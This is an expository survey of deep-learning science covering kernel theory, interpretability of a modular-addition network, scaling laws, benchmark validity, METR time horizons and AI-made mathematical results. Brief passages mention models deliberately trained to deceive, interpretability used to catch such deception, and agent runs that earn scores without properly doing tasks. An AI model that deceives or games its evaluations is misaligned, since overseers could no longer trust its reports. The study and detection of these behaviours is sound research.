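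The idea is that very wide networks stay on the straight stretch. Suppose a layer has n neurons and the output is their sum divided by √n. To raise the output by 1, training needs to shift each neuron's contribution by 1/√n, because n shifts of that size add up to √n, and dividing by √n gives 1. With 10,000 neurons, each shift is 0.01. At infinite width the parameters barely move, yet the network still fits its training data. A fixed table, called the neural tangent kernel, then governs the whole of training. Lyu and colleagues analysed the same kind of matrix to explain gating.

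The theory predicts that a real network will behave like its linearised copy early in training, that the match will be closer for wider networks, and that it will fade as training continues. In 2019, Lee and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with their linearised copies and saw the early match.

The fading turned out to matter more, because real networks learn features, meaning internal patterns that help with the task, whereas the infinitely wide network keeps its random initial patterns. Simon and colleagues note that the linearised theory is therefore often too pessimistic about how much data networks need. Theorists avoided this problem by dividing the output by n instead of √n. Each contribution must then shift by a fixed amount, however wide the network is, so the features change.

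This correction led to a practical recipe. Developers normally have to lower the learning rate as they widen a network, and finding the best value for a huge model is expensive. Under the new scaling, the best learning rate stays nearly constant, so they can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues concede that the proof concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the recipe works so well at practical sizes. Even so, the recipe is an example of idealised theory reaching engineering practice, which Diaz-Rodriguez says is rare.

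Theory has also explained a puzzling observation. When researchers train a network on all its data at every step with learning rate η, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η and stays near that value. If the loss were a simple bowl with curvature λ, each step would multiply the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeded 2/η, each step would overshoot by more than the last, and training would diverge. Later work showed that overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, and the resulting numerical predictions closely match experiments. The theory does not yet fully cover training on small batches of data, which is how developers train language models.

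### A network that adds on a circle

Interpretability researchers try to work out which internal steps of a trained network produce its answers. In a classic success, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) dissected a small network that had learned modular addition, or addition on a loop, like counting hours on a clock. On a loop of 113 numbers, 55 + 71 goes once round and 13 further, so the answer is 13 (example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Nanda and colleagues trained the network, a one-layer Transformer, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, without giving it any rule.

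The network adds two numbers modulo 113 by treating them as rotations. For example, 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn and 71 becomes 71/113. Together they make 126/113 of a turn, which ends at the same position as 13/113, so the answer is 13. The network's first step converts each number into the sine and cosine of an angle. Its middle layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, following trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The last step compares the result with the angle of every possible answer from 0 to 112 and scores each answer by the cosine of the difference. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the angles match.

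With a single dial, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. The network uses five dials, whose hands turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the one just described. On the first of these, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998, barely less than the correct answer, 13, but on the second it scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and 21 totals about 1.4.

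Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network, a direct kind of test that few explanations of neural networks have passed. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been noise. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

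Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues study how it formed. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on other pairs until roughly 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". The rotation method had been forming since about pass 1,400 and was in place by pass 9,400. The jump came afterwards, while training was removing the memorised answers. In this case, at least, an ability that seemed to appear suddenly had developed gradually. But they knew what to measure only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

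Even this explanation has gaps. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that it describes what the middle layer computes but not how the neurons there compute it. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same task use a different method, which they named "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method described here.

### How far the method reaches in large models

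In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on ordinary text and could add two numbers below 100 with 77 to 98 per cent accuracy. They represent numbers on a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the circle of 10, for instance, corresponds to its last digit.

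To check that the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal record of that number with its record of the correct number. Inserting the full record raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only a fitted nine-component helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition. It did worse than the standard summary on multiplying by 1.5, so the model must also store numbers in some other way.

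By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, held in particular neurons, rather than with a single algorithm. Researchers still disagree about how models add two-digit numbers, which suggests how hard it would be to explain how they write an essay or a proof.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, is the broadest recent assessment. It reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract recognisable features from models with billions of parameters. They do this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers have also used internal activity alone to detect hidden misbehaviour that ordinary testing missed in models deliberately trained to deceive.

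These successes fall well short of a full explanation. Barez and colleagues write that methods needing little compute give only a coarse picture, while tracing the detailed chain of steps can take more compute than is practical for the largest models. Tracing is harder still in newer designs such as mixture-of-experts models, where changing the activity in one layer may alter which experts the later layers use. Researchers then struggle to tell which change caused the effect they see.

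### What interpretability researchers doubt

Many of the detailed explanations describe a simpler network that researchers build to reproduce the original model's internal activity. Two networks can give the same output by different steps, so the copy may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack ones that it has. Barez and colleagues conclude that this matters for safety, because failing to find a mechanism for deception in the copy does not show that the original has none. They suggest testing the copy by making matching changes inside both networks and checking that they respond alike, but regard the problem as unsolved.

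It is also unclear what counts as an explanation. Several descriptions can fit the same behaviour and experimental results, and a label such as "borzoi detector" partly reflects the researcher's choice of words. Barez and colleagues leave open whether the field should expect one correct description or accept several. They also complain that research groups judge their methods by incompatible measures, and propose comparing the methods on small networks whose mechanisms are already known.

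Some researchers in the field have responded by lowering their ambitions. Simon and colleagues describe a split between an "ambitious" camp that still wants a full scientific explanation and a "pragmatic" camp that wants tools for particular jobs, such as catching a specific kind of misbehaviour. The pragmatists have a good case, because a detector can be useful even if nobody knows everything it responds to, but for the same reason its usefulness is weak evidence that researchers understand the model. Barez and colleagues go further and call the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

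### Why does the loss fall so regularly?

Theories of scaling laws try to explain the exponents in the Chinchilla formula, one for the size penalty and one for the data penalty.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines the size penalty. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list, or its number of dimensions, is the model's width. The model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. There can only be as many completely independent directions as dimensions, so most of the representations must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

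Liu and colleagues built a toy network to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When they discouraged overlap between features, the network stored the most common ones and dropped the rest. Its loss then depended on how common the dropped features were, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When they encouraged overlap, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between well-spread directions in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width m roughly halves the interference and the resulting loss, almost regardless of how common each feature is.

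This predicts that the size penalty should fall as 1/width, an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between the models' token directions did shrink roughly as 1/width, and the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. Chinchilla's published results imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to 1, though 1 lies just outside the stated margins. The overlap measurement is the better part of the test because it checks the proposed cause as well as the curve. The theory does not cover training data and includes only a rough argument about the number of layers.

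*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the data penalty. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and in a small training set these relations can't be distinguished from chance coincidences. More data makes them detectable, so the model learns to use more of the preceding text and its predictions improve.

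Two measurements of the text predict how fast the loss falls as data grows. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the relation between two tokens weakens in proportion to their distance to the power −0.88. The uncertainty about the next token exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to the length of the preceding text to the power −0.325. Chance noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so the predicted exponent for the loss is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. Ten times as much data should let the model use about 3.7 times as much preceding text and cut the avoidable loss by about 35 per cent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the same calculation gives an exponent of 0.141.

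Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models from scratch on both collections, and the measured slopes agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range. They had not adjusted the theory to fit the slopes, so this was a much harder test than drawing a curve through existing results. However, they estimated the 0.325 by training language models, since nobody can count every possible long passage directly. Their models also used only a few tens of preceding tokens, whereas commercial models can take in more than 100,000.

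These two theories are compatible, since they explain different penalties. Other results are harder to reconcile. A common suggestion is that the loss follows a power law because language does, for example in how often words occur. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained Transformers on random walks through networks of points and found scaling laws even where the data's correlations contained no power law. Yet Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a law for model width in which word frequencies do matter, and their curves closely match experiments on real text. They consider first-principles explanations still limited "even in simple settings". Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that we "still do not know" why the loss follows a power law at all.

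### Is prediction without a mechanism science?

On one view, scaling laws are clearly scientific progress, even before anyone can explain them. Kepler described the orbits of the planets, and Boyle the pressure of gases, before anyone could derive their rules from deeper principles. Simon and colleagues place scaling laws in this tradition and expect an explanation to follow. Dellsén's account of progress also supports counting scaling laws as progress, because it defines the ability to predict correctly as a form of understanding.

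The opposing view is that we can trust a prediction beyond the tested cases only when we know what produces it. Diaz-Rodriguez makes this argument to people who see machine learning as engineering, saying that even engineers need to understand mechanisms to make lasting progress. For example, Kaplan's scaling law fitted the data well but still misled developers about how large their models should be. Yet careful experiments exposed that mistake without a theory of why scaling works. Scaling laws are therefore science, but they provide little indication of where they will fail.

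Defenders of the field often cite the steam engine, as LeCun did. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of such engines until 1824. Simon and colleagues add that thermodynamics, which grew out of this work, went on to explain far more than engines. The example shows that a theory can still emerge after a century of useful engineering without one.

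The comparison with engines is imperfect. Engine builders knew the purpose of every valve they designed, while AI developers design the training procedure and have to discover afterwards what the network has learned. Carnot's limit on efficiency holds for any fluid in the cylinder, but a network's behaviour depends heavily on its training text, so Simon and colleagues think a theory of learning will also need a theory of data. Carnot derived his limit from an argument about heat, whereas the lowest possible loss in the Chinchilla formula is an estimate fitted to data, which changed when Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit.

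AI researchers have one advantage over Carnot's contemporaries, who could not follow the molecules in a cylinder. Anyone who trains a network can record every parameter at every step of training. Other researchers can see these records only if the developer publishes them, and the developers of the largest commercial models have not published theirs.

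## Do higher benchmark scores mean greater real capability?

Benchmark scores are the main evidence that language models have become more capable. A rising score usually reflects some improvement, but often a narrower one than the test's name suggests. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school math word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its designers scored models by counting the final answers that exactly matched the correct ones. To conclude that a model with a higher score reasons better, we have to assume that the problems require reasoning, that they are typical of problems that do, and that the model did not reach the answers in some other way. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, depends on assumptions like these.

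### What do the tests measure?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers deal with this problem. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, filtering by keyword and with the help of a language model. Twenty-nine specialists then answered the same questions about each paper.

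Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers took all their questions from easily available datasets in 12.3 per cent of cases, and some of their questions in another 27.0 per cent. This can skew a test unintentionally. For example, AIME, an American school competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score would not predict how it does with larger numbers. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell a small lead from chance variation.

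The review covers papers up to 2024 and mostly records what researchers wrote about their tests. About half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered evidence of construct validity, but a benchmark without such evidence may still be a good test. The findings also depend on the reviewers' judgement. For the 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

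About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a model can fail on format alone. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) report an example in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*. A pre-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 4.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, under strict formatting rules, and 61.8 per cent when the researchers relaxed them. A developer could therefore have reported a large gain after teaching the model only the expected format.

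*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* applies psychologists' two standard checks for construct validity to language models. Across models, scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other, and they should do so more strongly than they correlate with scores on tests of other abilities. An overall ranking hides differences between abilities. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests, while Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

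### Contamination and training for the test

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of unseen questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 68 per cent, because it gets the memorised fifth right and 60 per cent of the rest, but it is no better at solving new problems. Test designers can reduce the risk by writing new questions or keeping them secret, and developers can delete training text that resembles the test. Reusing old questions increases the risk, and 42.6 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused at least some material from an earlier benchmark.

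Developers can train a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions. Hassid and colleagues describe a cycle that has become common. Researchers publish a hard new benchmark on which models do badly, developers collect or generate many similar problems for post-training, and within about a year the models score too high for the benchmark to be much use.

To test how well a model could perform from practice alone, they used an openly available design, Qwen-2.5, in four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some models on about 3.2 million mathematics questions with answers and others on 2.6 million programming questions with answers, each for about 100 billion tokens. They used three starting points for each model: normal pre-training on 18 trillion tokens, pre-training on only 10 billion tokens of general text, and random parameters with no previous training on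 ordinary text. The creators of both datasets had already removed questions that closely resembled the tests.

The table gives the percentage of problems that the largest models solved in one attempt. The first row uses the relaxed rules for presenting answers.

| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pre-training, no practice | 56.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
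| Random start, then practice | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| Very short pre-training, then practice | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Full pre-training, then practice | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

Without any pre-training, the model scored 65 to 86 per cent as high as its fully pre-trained counterpart. A good score on these tests therefore does not show that a model has the broad knowledge that pre-training provides. It also does not show a general ability to reason, because even after full pre-training, models that had practised only mathematics did badly at programming, and vice versa.

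Hassid and colleagues conclude that post-training works mainly by fitting models to the kinds of problem developers will test them on. They reasoned that if post-training only unlocked abilities acquired earlier, a model without pre-training should fail. But the model may instead have learned some real mathematics from 100 billion tokens of worked examples. Other models often write the solutions in such datasets, so this model may also have benefited indirectly from their pre-training.

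The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, an important part of current practice that needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. It also trained each model on one subject, whereas developers mix many. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge both limits and stress that pre-training remains critical. Their results are a good reason to doubt that a high score in competition mathematics indicates ability in other work, but they do not show that the mathematical skill is fake.

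### Choosing which score to publish

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Answers are hard to memorise because there are no fixed questions. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of the votes. However, the votes record which answer users preferred, and a user may not notice that a pleasant answer is wrong. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

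In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues audited Chatbot Arena using records of about 2 million votes on 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 private versions in the first three months of 2025. The audit found no private tests by academic laboratories.

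Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions of a model are equally good. If the chance error in each score has a standard deviation of σ, the best of two identical versions will on average score about 0.6σ too high, the best of ten about 1.5σ and the best of 27 about 2σ. Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If the margins of error, about 20 points either way, are the usual 95 per cent margins, σ is about 10, so a company with 27 identical versions could expect about 20 extra points from luck.

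Companies test versions that differ from one another, so picking the best one raises the score more. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a true difference in quality, and a company that releases the version users prefer has done nothing wrong. But the winner's published score will be too high on average. The size of the effect is hard to tell from the paper, which reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

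The companies also received more of the site's data. Proprietary models accounted for 61.4 per cent of it, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9 per cent. To measure the data's effect, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test made from similar requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The extra data helped little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to ArenaHard. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had asked the organisers why its model appeared so rarely. That is a reason to read their recommendations with some care, though anyone with similar access could repeat the experiment with identical copies.

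### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in human working time, which is easier to interpret than a percentage. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The agent usually finishes much faster than the human.

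To find the horizon, METR fits a curve that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, or the value of t at which p is one half, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and an s of 1 has an 80 per cent chance on a 30-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one. These chances are averages, and results vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

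GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes, a doubling roughly every seven months. Growth has been faster since. In January 2026, when the leading model stood at about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached about 12 hours within weeks, and called the forecast much too conservative. METR published its latest update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

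The exact figures are uncertain for the best models. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of those 31. The 12-hour estimate that Cotra quotes has a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

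Outside analysts trust the trend more than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

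Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon may also not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

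METR guards against some of the problems described earlier by keeping many tasks private and having staff look for runs in which a model earned the score without properly doing the task. But the tasks are still cleaner than most work, because they come with complete instructions and a program can mark the result. METR compares the agent to a new employee or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. It also reports that its agents did worse on messier tasks and when it judged their work as a whole.

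### Do programmers work faster with AI?

A model that can complete tasks alone may still be of little help to someone who knows the work well. METR tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had.

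At the time, models were already completing many hour-long tasks in METR's other tests. The results probably differ partly because those tests compare a model with a person new to the project, while the developers in the trial knew their code very well. The trial also shows that people are poor judges of their own speed, which matters for every survey that relies on such judgments.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and that the new developers took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero effect.

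METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the experiment was losing the developers and tasks that benefited most. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was hard to measure how long a task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis that deliberately leans towards large effects, estimates speedups of 5 to 25 per cent.

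Sceptics can therefore no longer use the 2025 slowdown as evidence about current tools. METR believes developers were faster with AI by early 2026, and the models have improved greatly since then. Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the gain. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported that AI made them three times as fast at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

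### Tasks without an answer key

In the autumn of 2026, much of the debate shifted to tasks that programs can't grade. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between models' performance on verifiable tasks, where a program can check success, and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology. But they object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, on which models have improved fastest. When they had leading agents do open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

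METR's November update supports part of this argument. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the gap because it needs checkable answers.

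Tests on ordinary office and freelance work support the same conclusion. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 projects from freelance marketplaces. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on only 2.5 per cent of them. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so that score doesn't show how well current ones perform. A more recent test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

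These results are good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence about whether it is growing. Open-ended tests are new and expensive, so hardly anyone has repeated the same one on several generations of models. Some also use a pass mark, which can hide steady improvement, as in Schaeffer's examples of apparently sudden abilities. If designs for new AI tests improved from terrible to poor, the number of useful ones would stay at zero.

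The answer also depends on how we measure the gap. METR has found roughly similar exponential trends in several subjects, at different levels. If models can handle four-hour tasks in one field and one-hour tasks in another, and both lengths grow tenfold, the difference grows from three hours to 30, but the ratio stays at four to one. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly, which would give a better answer.

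A dispute about work inside AI companies has a similar difficulty. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares published forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A large gap is expected because real research is messier than METR's tasks. But the benchmark figures came from converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, so the conversion may account for some of the difference.

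That index also underlies a prominent claim that AI is speeding up its own development. METR studied this at Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this finding as a sign that AI may soon fully automate AI research. Outsiders will find the evidence difficult to assess because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. The two leading models on the index also still fell short of Epoch AI's employees, so a doubled rate of progress on the index may not mean that progress in useful work has sped up as much.

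### Why might profits lag behind ability?

Slow profits would be strong evidence against the models' ability only if companies could quickly turn that ability into profit. Kapoor and colleagues argue that they cannot, because people and organisations change more slowly than the technology. They cite medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think this should prompt research into making trials faster and more efficient, though people who point out the obstacle often stop there.

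The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a job. Suppose programming takes 30 per cent of an engineer's week and AI makes it three times as fast. Programming now takes 10 per cent of the original week, but meetings, planning and reviews still take 70 per cent, so the engineer saves only 20 per cent. Even that saving may not become profit, because the engineer may spend the time on less valuable tasks, and a company whose competitors have the same tools may have to pass the savings on to its customers.

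## Have language models made scientific discoveries?

Language models have made discoveries in mathematics, including several that specialists had sought for decades. The evidence from other fields is weaker. In physics, models can carry out difficult calculations that experts set for them. In AI research, agents in one careful experiment did all the engineering but could not turn it into a good paper.

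An early claim about mathematics was badly exaggerated. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, objected that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found already published solutions. This was useful, but it was not what Weil had claimed, and he deleted the post.

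Genuine results were modest as of late May 2025. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs and an automatic search keeps the ones that score best. Mathematicians had by then tried it on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought that an expert in the right area could have obtained any one of these results.

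### The unit distance problem

A year later, an OpenAI model settled a question Erdős had asked in 1946. If we place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n pairs, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair is shared by two points.

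We can get more unit pairs by shrinking the grid. The distance from (0, 0) to (1, 2) is √5, because 1² + 2² = 5, and every point away from the edges has eight others at that distance. If we shrink the grid until √5 becomes one unit, it contains about 4n unit pairs. Some other distances give even more.

| Distance that becomes one unit | Neighbours at that distance | Unit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2n |
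| √5 | 8 | 4n |
| √65 (65 = 5 × 13) | 16 | 8n |
| √1105 (1105 = 5 × 13 × 17) | 32 | 16n |

The doubling comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two Gaussian factors. For example, 5 is (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 is (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). To find points at distance √65, we multiply one factor of 5 by one factor of 13. The product (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i. These give 65 = 4² + 7² and 65 = 8² + 1². Each further prime of this kind adds a choice between two factors, so it doubles the number of neighbours.

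However, each prime also makes the distance longer, and the grid has to be big enough to contain it. The number of pairs therefore grows only as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. Since C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most mathematicians agreed for nearly 80 years.

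The model proved them wrong with a construction that gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. As OpenAI (2026) explains, the proof replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries create many more differences of length one. It shows that suitable systems exist by using infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which number theorists knew well but nobody expected to matter for points on a plane.

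The model did not work out a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton has since shown that 0.014 is possible. With this value, each millionfold increase in points raises the guaranteed number of pairs per point by about 21 per cent, whereas the grid's gains shrink as points are added. The exact exponent is still unknown. It is at least 1.014, and mathematicians have known since 1984 that it cannot exceed 4/3.

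OpenAI's researchers gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems, and it found the proof without a mathematician steering it. Outside mathematicians then checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In that paper, Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether we now understand discrete geometry better, because number theory had turned out to bear on such questions far more than anyone suspected. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof the first result from an AI working autonomously that was exciting in itself. OpenAI chose which reactions to publish, but Bloom at least had been willing to correct the company seven months earlier.

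### Two more counterexamples

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on the social network X. It was 216 characters long, according to a news report that Human Progress quotes.

The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. Where it is not zero, the map is reversible near that point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map as a whole is reversible too. Alpöge's map turns three numbers into three numbers. As monkfrom.earth's *A Mathematician Used Claude Fable to Find a Counterexample* explains, its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs give the same output, so the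 map as a whole is not reversible.

Anyone with algebra software can check both facts. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did so in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step. They also report that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on the blog What's new, that the map is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

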